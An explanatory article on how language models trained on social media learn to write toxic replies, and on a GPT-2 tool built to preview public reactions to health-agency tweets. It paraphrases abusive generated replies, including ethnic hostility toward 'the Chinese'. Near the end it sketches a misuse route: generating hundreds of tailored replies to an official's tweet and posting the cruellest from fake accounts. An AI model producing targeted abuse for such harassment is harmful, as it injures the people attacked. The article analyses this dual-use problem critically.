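# Toxic replies from language models that imitate social media, and the dual-use problem of tools that need them

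## How a model trained on social media comes to write hostile replies

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every word that might come next. A sampling routine picks one word, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Training a language model on social media posts and the replies to them produces a reply generator, which takes a post and writes replies people might make to it. Social scientists use reply generators to study online argument without recruiting participants. Organisations can use them to see how the public might answer a message before it goes out, as one research team proposed for public health messages in 2022.

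Real replies on social media are often hostile, so a model that imitates them writes hostile replies too. Researchers usually call this hostility toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Removing it makes the generator safer to use but less accurate wherever the real public is rude. A tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A reply generator is a clear case, because a program that can show an agency the abuse a message will draw can also write that abuse for someone who wants to post it.

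### Predicting the next word

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it works on the same principle as its successors, and much of the early research on toxic output used it. Its smallest version has 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn an input text into a set of probabilities. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. At each point in a page, the training program computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), compares them with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training consists entirely of these steps, none of which marks a sentence as true, kind or abusive.

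A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of texts. To build a model that writes replies, a developer formats each example as a post followed by a real reply. The developer can count only the model's errors in predicting the reply, so that it learns to answer posts rather than write them.

In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how users reply to political tweets. They collected English and German tweets and replies from the first half of 2023 and grouped the replies by author. Each training example contained three earlier exchanges by one user and a fourth tweet, and the model had to predict the user's real reply to that tweet. They used 5,000 examples per language to fine-tune Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, and each run took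 about 100 minutes on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning brought the model's replies closer to human ones on every type of measure they tried. One measure compares how replies cluster by meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. Similarity to real replies on this measure rose from 0.90 to 0.96 in English and from 0.80 to 0.97 in German.

### Why the loss keeps the hostility

Training reduces a number called the loss. For language models this is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever actually came next, averaged over the training text. A prediction adds almost nothing to the loss if it is confident and correct, but a great deal if it is confident and wrong.

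Suppose that 40 of every 100 replies to a certain kind of post are hostile, and treat each reply as a single choice between hostile and civil. A model that gives hostility a probability of 40% pays −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 for each hostile reply in the data and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 for each civil one. Its average loss is

0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.51 ≈ 0.67.

A politer model that gives hostility only 5% pays next to nothing for the civil replies (0.05 each) but 3.00 for every hostile one:

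0.4 × 3.00 + 0.6 × 0.05 ≈ 1.23.

So training penalises the politer model. It would penalise an excessively rude one as well:

| Probability the model gives to a hostile reply | Average loss when 40% of real replies are hostile |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 |
| 20% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.05 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probability of producing a hostile reply equals the frequency of hostile replies in the data, whatever that frequency is. The model learns hostility because it is in the data, not because the loss formula favours it.

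A real model generates a reply token by token, rather than choosing once between hostile and civil. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same arithmetic applies to whole replies.

A model can lower its loss further by predicting which posts draw more hostile replies. If half the posts in the collection draw 70% hostile replies and the other half 10%, the average is again 40%. A model that assigns 40% to every post has a loss of 0.67, while a model that can tell the two kinds apart gets down to about 0.47. Training therefore rewards a model for learning which posts make people angry, which is what a communications office would want to know.

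The model imitates only the data that its developer collected. If moderators deleted the worst replies before the data was collected, the model's rate of hostile replies will tend towards the lower rate that remained. If the data consists of political quarrels, the model may give a quarrelsome answer to a post about gardening.

### How sampling changes the mix

After training, a program uses the model's probabilities to generate replies, and its settings can make those replies match the training data less closely. The main setting is temperature. At temperature 1, the program draws each token with the probability that the model computed. Lower temperatures make the likelier tokens even more likely, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely one. In the two-way example above, where hostile replies have a probability of 40%, a temperature of 0.6 would cut them to about 34%, and a temperature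 of 0 would eliminate them.

Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so with p at 0.9, an insult with a 5% chance can be excluded. Münker and colleagues generated their replies with Qwen3's defaults (a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.9). These values are sensible for producing readable text, but they introduce error when the goal is to estimate what share of the public will be abusive. A study that reports a toxicity rate without its sampling settings therefore leaves out part of the measurement.

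### One prompt put to three models

An early experiment shows how completely fine-tuning data can set a model's tone. In *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (2021), Feldman, Tiwari and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, each on American tweets that used a different name for the virus. The "covid" set had about 7 million tweets and represented the general public. The "sars-cov-2" set had 25,768 and leaned towards scientific discussion. The "chinavirus" set had 14,950, and the researchers chose it for the term's arguably racist connotations.

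They then gave all three models the same short openings, typically three to seven words long, and collected 1,000 continuations of each. One opening was "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on infectious disease. The sars-cov-2 model mostly continued with words like "professor", "scientist" and "physician". The chinavirus model produced tweets calling Fauci a liar and a demagogue. An automatic classifier rated 53.6% of the sars-cov-2 model's continuations as positive, 33.1% of the covid model's and 13.3% of the chinavirus model's. With "Donald Trump is a", the chinavirus model was the most favourable, at 44.4% positive, and the other two were near 28%.

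The starting model and the prompts were the same throughout, so the difference came from the tweets, and fewer than 15,000 of them were enough to produce it. The program was also doing more than looking up old posts. The phrase "For the pandemic, we blame" appeared in none of the 18 million real tweets that Feldman and colleagues had gathered, but the covid model still completed it, naming Trump in 35% of cases and China in 13.5%.

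They measured sentiment, though. A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a text is, often on a scale from −1 to 1, and a text can be negative without being toxic. "My mother died of this and I am frightened" is a very negative reply, but it isn't rude. "So happy to see these clowns lose their jobs" is an insult that might get a positive score for its cheerful wording. An 87% negative rate about Fauci therefore doesn't show how much was abuse and how much was civil distrust. Anyone checking a reply generator's fidelity, meaning how closely its replies match real ones, needs to measure both sentiment and toxicity and also compare the meaning of the replies.

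### What a toxicity score measures

Most published toxicity figures come from Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It scores a text from 0 to 1, estimating how likely readers are to see it as toxic. Researchers commonly count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher, though some studies use 0.7 or 0.8.

The score is hard to interpret. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, treated it as a probability because Jigsaw calibrates it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of comments. If the score is perfectly calibrated on that balanced set, but only 4% of comments in a stream are toxic, then by Bayes' rule a comment scoring 0.9 has only about a 27% chance of being toxic. One scoring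 0.5 has a 4% chance, the same as a comment picked at random. Absolute rates of toxicity are therefore uncertain. A comparison between real and generated replies is more reliable if the same version of the classifier scores both, but even then the errors may not cancel. When Gehman's team checked texts by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents, but on 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2.

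The classifier also makes known errors, because it scores a short text alone, without information about who is speaking to whom. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and report that it over-flags African American English, slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself, and replies that argue against hate. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It also misses hatred that depends on background knowledge, and it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. A developer could therefore closely match a reply generator's toxicity scores to those of real replies and still get the veiled insults wrong.

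Even the widely used definition of toxicity is questionable. It ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion, but some readers stay for the fight. Hartmann's team cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing each change. When other researchers rescored the same prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version of the model, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%.

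Google is closing Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old texts or score new ones. To reduce the loss, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

### Ordinary prompts are enough

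A base model can write a hostile reply even when the prompt, the text it continues or answers, is an everyday post. Discussion of harmful output from AI systems often concerns attacks, in which someone words a request cleverly to get around a model's safeguards, but a base model has no such safeguards.

Gehman and colleagues published the standard early demonstration in 2020. They drew 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts. They then had five models of the time write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones.

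The 48% is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries, not the share of GPT-2's output that was toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would mean about 2.6% per try. Risk varies between prompts, so the true average was somewhat higher, but still a few per cent. That is the same order of magnitude as the toxicity in GPT-2's training text, where the team found that 4.3% of documents were over the threshold. Users had shared at least 40,000 of the training documents, toxic or not, on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined.

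An experiment that changed the training data gives better evidence than the resemblance does. After further training on toxic web documents, GPT-2 gave at least one toxic continuation for 77% of the harmless prompts. After further training on non-toxic documents, the figure was 23%.

Later work on larger models found a similar pattern. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the technical report on DeepMind's *Gopher* family of models, found that more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. The increase was steeper in larger models, although the continuations stayed less toxic than the prompts. A bigger reply generator should therefore match the tone of a thread more closely, whether hostile or civil. The report also concluded that the choice of training data matters more than model size.

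Meta's OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, was trained partly on Reddit conversations. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that it wrote toxic continuations more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and they suspected that the unmoderated social media text was the cause. The model was also markedly better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, which they attributed partly to the same text. They wrote that this familiarity with toxic language "may or may not be desirable", depending on the application.

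### Why chat assistants are politer

Most people who use a language model today use an instruction-tuned model, which is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and usually also to be polite and refuse harmful requests. Part of this training is ordinary fine-tuning, with the same loss as before, on examples of a helpful assistant's answers. Another part typically uses human ratings, where people compare answers and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. Neither part trains the model to match the mix of things that strangers say to each other online.

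Instruction tuning greatly reduces toxicity. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity figure was 20.33% for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 2.58% for the tuned version. For Mistral 7B, it was 21.67% and 4.67%. (The paper calls this figure an average score, which cannot be right because it exceeds the average maximum for toxic prompts. It is presumably a share of prompts or outputs.) On toxic prompts, the tuned versions still reached 62.79% and 79.26%, against roughly 99% for the base models. *DecodingTrust* (2023), using Gehman's test of 25 attempts, found an even lower rate on harmless prompts for OpenAI's later GPT models, around 1%, compared with 48% for GPT-2. Perspective was retrained between the two tests, which may explain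 some of that gap, but hardly most of it.

Politeness makes a model worse at imitating social media users. In the German and English tests by Münker and colleagues, the model that was prompted but not fine-tuned wrote replies with far more positive emotion than people did. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of design choices in simulated social networks, starts from the same problem, that commercial models are designed to be pleasant, unlike social media users. In that study, fine-tuning on social media posts improved the models' scores, on average, on a benchmark of how well they predict human responses, though one model that was already strong did not improve.

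A little further training can also undo the reduction in toxicity that instruction tuning achieves. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary questions, summaries and writing tasks with no intentionally toxic content. They tested the models on 2,400 prompts, many chosen for severity, and scored the output with a hate-speech classifier. Google's instruction tuning had cut the toxic share of Gemma-2-2B's output from 6.6% to 0.6%, but training on Dolly raised it to 6.0%. Every model except Llama 2 became more toxic. A developer who fine-tunes a polite model on social media replies is therefore adding hostile examples and, quite possibly, weakening the earlier training.

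### A peacemaking task that turned toxic

Both effects seem to be at work in an experiment that used a model to write counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a toxic comment or calm its author down. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) started with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions on about 7,500 comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit to make the model sound natural there. All versions then answered the same 128 toxic comments.

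The model without fine-tuning produced no reply above the 0.5 threshold. When it was tuned only on a collection of model answers to hate speech, 0.8% of its replies exceeded the threshold. Adding the Reddit replies raised the rate to 13.3%. Across all the configurations tested, Reddit fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7.

The team attributed the toxic replies to the training data rather than to the model copying the abusive user, because versions that were also given the user's past comments were slightly less toxic than those that were not (7.6% against 9.9%). Perspective scored 19.36% of the Reddit pairs over the threshold, compared with 4.95% and 1.46% for the two counterspeech collections. But the training data does not fully explain the toxicity, since a version tuned on the cleanest of the three collections, and given the user's past comments, still wrote toxic replies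 5.5% of the time. That looks more like the erosion that Hawkins and colleagues found than like imitation of hostile examples.

The prompts here were abusive, so the 13.3% doesn't show how often the model would be toxic when replying to a neutral announcement. Toxicity was also less common than a failure to moderate. About 80% of the replies from that same version showed no attempt at moderation, such as an appeal to a norm or a request to the other person. They were short, ordinary thread remarks, and the human judges found them less artificial than the untuned model's longer, more formulaic replies, but also less adequate and less persuasive. (The judges saw none of the toxic replies, because the team had selected typical examples.) The replies failed as counterspeech, but someone building a reply generator would count much of the same change as a gain in fidelity.

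## The tool that previewed replies to public health tweets

Throughout the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies used Twitter to tell people when to wear masks, how schools could reopen and why to get vaccinated. Many of the replies were furious. In *Should we tweet this?*, Sanders, Ray-Majumder and colleagues (2022) proposed a tool for previewing such replies before posting. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on real responses to health agencies. A social media manager would type in a draft, read 30 generated replies, and reword the draft if the replies looked bad. Some of the generated replies were abusive, and the team left them in, arguing that an accurate preview needs them.

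### Collecting the replies

The team built two collections from Twitter's live stream. The COVID-19 collection runs from March to September 2020 and holds 8,475 agency messages and 70,331 responses. The vaccine collection runs from October 2021 to January 2022 and holds 3,060 messages and 61,009 responses. The messages came from accounts of the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart, the ECDC. WHO's main account supplied more messages than any other.

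The responses included direct replies and quote tweets, in which a user shares a message and adds a comment. Many people who quote a health agency are passing on its advice. One of the real vaccine responses the team printed repeats the CDC's recommendation for pregnant women under an army medicine hashtag. So the model learned from promotional posts as well as from people replying to the agency.

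The collection method also affected how much hostility the model's training data contained. A live stream delivers tweets as people post them, so it catches replies that a moderator or the writer later deletes. But the team searched the stream by keyword, and every keyword for the vaccine collection concerned vaccines. The search would probably have missed a reply consisting only of "Resign, you liar". The collections may therefore contain too few bare insults, which are the most plainly toxic replies.

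### Training and testing the model

Sanders and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on each of the two collections. Each training example contained an agency's message, the name of the account that posted it, and one response, separated by special markers. A message with 20 responses appeared 20 times, each time with a different response. A WHO tweet about how children should wear masks appeared once with a joke about pupils trading superhero masks and again with a reply telling WHO to get lost. This repetition pushes the model towards producing the whole mix of responses instead of one typical answer. Including the account name lets the model learn that the CDC director's tweets attract different replies than WHO's do.

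For testing, the team set aside every message with at least 60 responses, which gave 155 COVID-19 messages and 140 vaccine messages. The messages left for training averaged only 5 responses in the first collection and 10 in the second, so the results are weak evidence of how the tool would do on an ordinary post with few responses.

The team divided the messages by number of responses and not by date, so the training replies came from the same months as the test messages. This makes the test easier than the tool's intended job, because an agency previewing a tweet has only past replies to train on, while the news that people will be angry about may have broken that morning. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that the 2020 model would not give accurate replies about booster shots or the return to offices, and that the tool would need regular retraining or a way to look up current events.

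Each model then wrote 30 replies to every test message. The sampling temperature was 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely. In a simple two-way choice where hostility has a 40% probability, that setting alone would raise it to about 43%. The program also used beam sampling, which keeps three partial replies going at once and favours the more probable ones, so it has the opposite effect. The team did not measure toxicity, so the combined effect on the share of hostile replies is unknown.

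### What the model wrote

The paper prints real and generated replies to four test messages. In one message, the CDC's director says that schools can open safely in the autumn of 2020. Real users accused the agency of taking bribes, endangering children and doing President Trump's bidding. The model generated similar replies that called the director a Trump puppet and a disgrace, demanded a resignation, and alleged complicity in thousands of deaths.

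Another message quoted WHO's director-general on the chance to put differences aside. Real users replied that WHO had lied on China's behalf, and the model generated replies with the same accusation. One of them warned WHO against "the Chinese" in general, not just China's government. Anyone who posted that reply would be spreading ethnic hostility, whatever the model's builders had intended.

The model's tone changed with the message, as the public's did, and both were milder in reply to the two vaccine messages. When the CDC urged pregnant women to get vaccinated, both real and generated replies worried about babies and asked about regulatory approval. When the director endorsed vaccines for children aged 5 to 11, the model's printed replies were mostly questions, thanks and general health advice, although one real user had called the agency's staff monsters.

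These examples show the model at its best because, for each message, the team printed the five generated replies that were closest on average to the real ones, and the five real replies closest to the generated ones. This selection illustrates shared themes reasonably well, but it can't show how often each theme came up. It also hides any abuse that appeared only in the generated replies.

### How closely the replies matched in meaning

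A model that writes 30 plausible replies could still be wrong about what people will say, so Sanders and colleagues needed a standard of comparison. Even real replies to the same tweet differ a great deal, so the team drew 60 real replies to each test message and split them into two samples of 30. The similarity between the two samples serves as a ceiling on how closely a model can be expected to match real replies. For a floor, they compared the first sample with 30 real replies to randomly chosen messages from the same collection.

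To compare meanings, they used a program that turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Replies with similar meanings get similar lists. For each real reply in the first sample, they found the closest match among the 30 generated ones. They converted each match's similarity into an error and plotted the share of real replies with a match within each level of error. The score is the area under that curve, and a higher score means closer matches.

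On the COVID-19 messages, the model scored 0.539, the second real sample 0.571 and the random replies 0.458. The model had therefore covered this much of the distance from floor to ceiling:

(0.539 − 0.458) / (0.571 − 0.458) = 0.081 / 0.113 ≈ 71.7%.

For the vaccine messages the figure was 66.7%. Both numbers mean that the model's replies were much closer in meaning to a fresh sample of real replies than to a random handful of pandemic tweets, not that seven in ten replies were right. That is a good result for a small model, especially against a fairly high baseline. The random replies were also about the pandemic and health agencies.

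The measure can miss differences in toxicity, though, because it tests only whether each real reply has at least one close match among the generated ones. Suppose 25 of 30 real users call for the director's resignation. A model that produces one such call and 29 thank-you notes could still score well, because the single call would match all 25. Embeddings also mainly capture the subject of a text, so "You're a disgrace, resign" and "I think the director should consider stepping down" would probably be close together. A model with all its rudeness removed might therefore score almost as well, so the 71.7% can't be used as evidence that the toxicity was needed.

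Sanders and colleagues compared the model with replies to random messages, but not with replies to the most similar earlier message. That would be a tougher and more practical test, since an agency that wants to know how people will react to a new tweet about masks can look up the replies to its last one. The researchers found that real replies in the vaccine collection were more alike from one message to the next, and concluded that a generator is more useful for the COVID-19 collection, where old replies are a poorer guide. An agency can also study the response after posting, as in *Identifying Public Response Topics to CDC COVID-19 Communications on Social Media* (2025), which sorted 25,027 real replies to CDC posts into topics. This generates no abuse, but the agency learns of a bad reception only after it has happened.

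### A weaker match in sentiment

The tool is meant to show whether a message will be well received, so the sentiment of the replies matters at least as much as their subject. The team used an existing classifier that estimates the probability that a tweet is negative, neutral or positive. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives a sentiment score between −1 and 1. They sorted the replies into negative, neutral and positive groups and used a chi-square test to check whether the group sizes differed between two samples. If the test found no significant difference, they counted the message as a match.

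On sentiment, the model matched the real replies for 55.5% of COVID-19 messages, compared with 43.9% for random replies and 72.9% for the second real sample. Sanders and colleagues did not calculate where the model fell within that range, but the same calculation as before puts it 40% of the way from random replies to the second real sample.

| Compared with the first real sample | Meaning, COVID-19 | Meaning, vaccines | Sentiment, COVID-19 | Sentiment, vaccines |
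|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second real sample (ceiling) | 0.571 | 0.616 | 72.9% | 63.6% |
| Generated replies | 0.539 | 0.592 | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Random replies (floor) | 0.458 | 0.544 | 43.9% | 43.6% |
| Model's position between floor and ceiling | 71.7% | 66.7% | 40% | 46% |

The ceiling for sentiment is oddly low. Two random samples of replies to the same message should differ significantly only about 5% of the time, but here they differed for 27% of the COVID-19 messages and 36% of the vaccine ones. A likely explanation is that the test treated one sample of 30 as exact and ignored its random error. That mistake alone would produce false positives about 22% of the time, and groups with very few replies would add more. If so, all the match rates are too low, but the ranking of the three comparisons probably still holds, since the same test produced them all.

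The model's results varied widely between accounts, which the averages don't show. On WHO's vaccine messages, the model matched real sentiment 34.8% of the time, compared with 43.5% for random replies and a ceiling of 82.6% for a second sample of real replies. These percentages fit a set of 23 messages, with 8, 10 and 19 matches respectively. A gap of two messages is too small to show that the model was worse than chance, but there is no sign that it helped. For the CDC's main account in the COVID-19 collection, the model and the random replies tied at 65.9%. The model did best with the CDC director, matching 57.7% of COVID-19 messages against 19.2% for random replies. Judging by the percentages, more than half of the model's overall advantage in that collection came from this one account.

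The model had scored 69.2% of the way to the ceiling on meaning for the same WHO vaccine messages. Its replies covered roughly the right subjects but got the mood wrong. Sanders and colleagues suggest this may be because they used one model for all the agencies, when the CDC's accounts drew more negative replies than WHO's. A WHO manager using this tool could have got a fair list of the public's concerns but a misleading impression of how angry people were.

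### Rewording a vaccination tweet

To show how an agency might use the tool, the team wrote a hypothetical tweet for the ECDC. The first draft began "It is your duty and responsibility to get vaccinated" and called vaccination the only way to end the pandemic. The model's 30 replies had a mean sentiment of −0.253. The ten replies that the team printed include claims that vaccines are poison, that vaccinated people are dying, and that forcing people to take an experimental drug is a crime.

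The team then softened the tone with a draft that opened "Thank you for doing your part by getting vaccinated!" and said that people could end the pandemic together. The mean sentiment of the replies rose by 0.47 to 0.218, on a scale that spans 2 points. With 30 replies per draft, chance could account for a difference of roughly 0.29 in either direction, so the model almost certainly responds differently to the two drafts. Some of the new replies still objected, including one that insisted the vaccine doesn't work at all.

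We don't know whether the public would do the same, because nobody posted either draft. The team's tests also measured how well the model matched replies to different messages, not whether it could predict the effect of rewording one. Agencies tend to thank people and lecture them on different occasions, so a model trained on past tweets can learn that thanks go with friendly replies even if the wording didn't cause the friendliness.

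The printed replies also suggest that part of the improvement may come from the model repeating the agency's own message. Five of the ten responses to the softer draft are slogans that promote vaccination or thank people for it, and two of those repeat phrases from the draft. Only one of the ten responses to the first draft is a slogan of this kind. The model had learned from quote tweets in which supporters pass on an agency's advice, so it can respond to a cheerful draft with similar cheerful messages, which the classifier scores as positive. Another five of the 20 printed replies mention Covaxin, an Indian vaccine, and several of them demand its approval. Those demands probably reflect a campaign that was active while the team was collecting tweets, rather than what Europeans in general would say to the ECDC.

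The softer draft also no longer asks people to get vaccinated, and instead thanks those who already have. When drafts are judged by how pleasant the predicted replies are, a writer can improve the result by asking less of readers.

### What a filter would do to the preview

The argument for keeping toxicity is easiest to test on this same example. Imagine that the developer adds a filter that deletes abusive replies before the manager sees them. The numbers that follow are hypothetical, apart from the published mean. Suppose the filter removes 12 of the 30 replies to the first draft, and that those 12 have an average sentiment of −0.8. The original 30 add up to 30 × (−0.253) = −7.59, and the deleted 12 to −9.6. The remaining 18 replies have a mean of

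(−7.59 + 9.6) / 18 ≈ 0.11.

Filtering the replies raises their mean sentiment by about 0.36 with the tweet unchanged. That is over three-quarters of the improvement the team got by rewriting the tweet. A manager who saw only the filtered replies would think the tweet's lecture about duty had been quite well received.

Filtering the replies to both drafts would not solve the problem, because the worse draft has more abuse to remove and so gains more from the filter. Suppose the filter also removes 4 replies averaging −0.8 from the second set. That set's mean rises from 0.218 to about 0.37, and the gap between the drafts shrinks from 0.47 to 0.26. An agency choosing between two messages would therefore see too small a difference when the real one was large.

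This supports the team's position, but the example depends on 12 of the 30 replies being toxic. In the collections researchers have measured, negative replies about public health are common, but toxic ones are much rarer. Sesagiri Raamkumar, Tan and Wee (2020), in *Measuring the Outreach Efforts of Public Health Authorities and the Public Response*, analysed 42,470 comments from the first weeks of 2020 on the CDC's Facebook posts about COVID-19. They classed 49.5% as negative, but only 728 (1.7%) scored 0.75 or more for toxicity on Perspective. (The abstract gives 0.01%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to a rounded proportion.) In *Characterizing the Anti-Vaxxers' Reply Behavior on Social Media* (2021), a study of Twitter disputes over vaccines, fewer than 3% of the replies each group sent to its opponents scored above 0.7.

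Human judges found more. Majmundar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Public Response to a Social Media Tobacco Prevention Campaign*, had two people code 1,242 comments on anti-smoking messages, using nearly the same definition of toxicity as Perspective. They rated 42.75% of the comments as negative in tone and 12.88% as toxic. At that rate, about 4 replies in 30 would be toxic, and at the CDC's Facebook rate there would be one at most in a typical set. The effect of the filter on the first draft then looks very different:

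| Replies removed from 30, averaging −0.8 | Mean sentiment of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.23 |
| 4 | −0.17 |
| 12 | 0.11 |

The real tobacco comments also show how much filtering out toxicity would change the level of disagreement. Of the 1,242 comments, 494 (39.8%) disagreed with the campaign, including 114 of the 160 toxic ones. Deleting all the toxic comments would leave 380 disagreeing comments out of 1,082, or 35.1%. This would make the public look friendlier to the campaign than it was, but by less than 5 percentage points, and more than three-quarters of the disagreeing comments would remain.

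Both the Facebook and the tobacco figures are probably too low. The CDC's policy allowed it to delete obscene comments, and Sesagiri Raamkumar and colleagues say that most of the toxic ones may have been removed before they collected the data. Majmundar and colleagues also left out deleted comments and those from blocked accounts. The Facebook comments predate the fights over masks, schools and vaccines. For a tweet like the CDC director's on reopening schools, 12 toxic replies in 30 is plausible. There is therefore a strong case for keeping toxicity for the messages that provoke the most abuse, but not for routine ones. Sanders and colleagues could have run a toxicity classifier over the real and generated replies to measure where their own messages fell in this range.

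The tool's accuracy also depends on how the developer removes toxic replies. If the developer filters the output, the tool can report that it hid 12 of 30 replies as abusive and still include their scores in the average, so the manager sees the correct mean of −0.253 without reading the insults. If the developer instead deletes toxic replies from the training data, the model writes 30 civil replies and nothing indicates that any are missing. To be accurate, the tool must account for the hostility, but it doesn't always have to show it to the user, and a system that forecasts only scores doesn't have to write the replies at all.

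The full text still has some value. A reply that calls the CDC's director a puppet is an insult, but it also accuses the White House of dictating health advice. A manager who knows only that 12 replies were abusive would miss that accusation. A polite paraphrase could convey it, but perhaps not the anger behind it. An agency may need to know how angry people are when it decides how many moderators to put on duty or whether a named official is likely to face harassment.

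### The ethics statement

Sanders and colleagues address the danger in a four-sentence statement near the end of the paper. They acknowledge the risk in using language models to imitate unfiltered public discourse, cite their own printed examples as evidence of how much "vitriol" the models can produce, and say that there is "obvious direction for misuse". They write that the intended users are social media representatives of "impactful organizations" who want an accurate view of how the public may receive their messages, and that this requires preserving the real meaning and sentiment of the discussion "regardless of its toxicity". They say that they do not support or condone any use of their methods, models or data that may "directly or indirectly cause harm to others".

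The short statement candidly names the harmful capability and gives a reason for keeping it. But it relies entirely on readers' goodwill, and sets out no filter, user registration, licence terms or way of finding out what people do with the tool. The team published their code and data on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, and anyone could already download GPT-2. They released only the tweets' identification numbers, to comply with Twitter's rules on redistributing content, so newcomers would have to fetch the text from Twitter. A person with access to Twitter's data could still rebuild the collections.

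Misusing such a model would take little extra work, because its output already has the form of a reply to a named account, often starting with the account's handle. Someone who wanted to harass a health official could enter the official's latest tweet, generate several hundred replies and post the cruellest from fake accounts. The model tailors its replies to the message and to the person who posted it, which makes both the preview and the abuse more effective. The team suggests that future work could let the user specify a responder's age or region, and extend the method to political organisations and large companies, which would make the model more useful for both purposes.

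The final sentence, on indirect harm, is so broad that it could cover the intended use. Suppose an agency has to issue an accurate but unwelcome warning, and the preview shows many angry replies. If the agency weakens the warning and fewer people take precautions, the tool has indirectly contributed to harm, even though the agency is an intended user and nobody meant any harm. The statement includes no guidance for that case.

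### Pleasant replies and healthier behaviour

Health agencies want people to get vaccinated or stay at home when they are ill, and friendly replies are useful to them mainly if they help with that. Ray-Majumder, writing for a Rensselaer website, hoped the tool would help social media managers "optimize messages for positive reception" and so help bring about the desired health decisions. The study did not test whether the tool improves reception or whether better reception changes health decisions. Sanders and colleagues reported no trial with a health agency but said one was needed, in which social media managers would compare the tool's predictions with the replies they actually received. That trial would not measure health decisions such as vaccination either.

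There is some evidence that gentler wording helps. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (Richards, Curcio and Hall, 2025) reports an April 2021 experiment with 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated. Each saw a mock CDC tweet. Some versions said "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" and others said "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible." On a seven-point scale, people rated the forceful wording as a greater threat to their freedom (3.97 against 3.09). Those who felt more threatened reported more anger and negative thoughts, which were in turn associated with a less favourable view of the vaccines. Through these reactions, the forceful wording was estimated to lower attitudes towards the vaccines by about a quarter of a point on another seven-point scale. This is in the same direction as the ECDC example. However, the participants were mostly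 young, and the researchers measured attitudes, not whether anyone got a vaccine.

The same experiment suggests that optimising for a pleasant reaction can backfire. Some versions of the tweet included a joke about surviving arcade ball pits as a child. People who found the tweet funnier were less angry, but the joke also increased anger and negative thoughts separately from how funny people found it, and this effect was nearly twice as large. A preview that showed the amusement but not the anger would have made the joke look like a good choice.

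Larger trials show that people's expectations can be poor predictors of behaviour. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested text messages on 3.66 million pharmacy customers in the United States and checked vaccination records afterwards. Both behavioural scientists and laypeople had predicted that offering a free ride to the pharmacy would work best. A plain reminder raised booster uptake within 30 days by about one percentage point, and adding the free ride raised it no further. The trial did not involve replies on social media, but the offer of a free ride would probably draw grateful ones.

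Agencies can also test drafts in survey experiments, by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups of people and then measuring their beliefs or intentions. This reaches the many people who read health messages but never reply, without generating any abuse. It is also fairly cheap. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024) gives a worked example in which producing two messages and testing them on 900 people costs $2,675. A reply generator would be faster, and cheaper per draft once someone had trained it.

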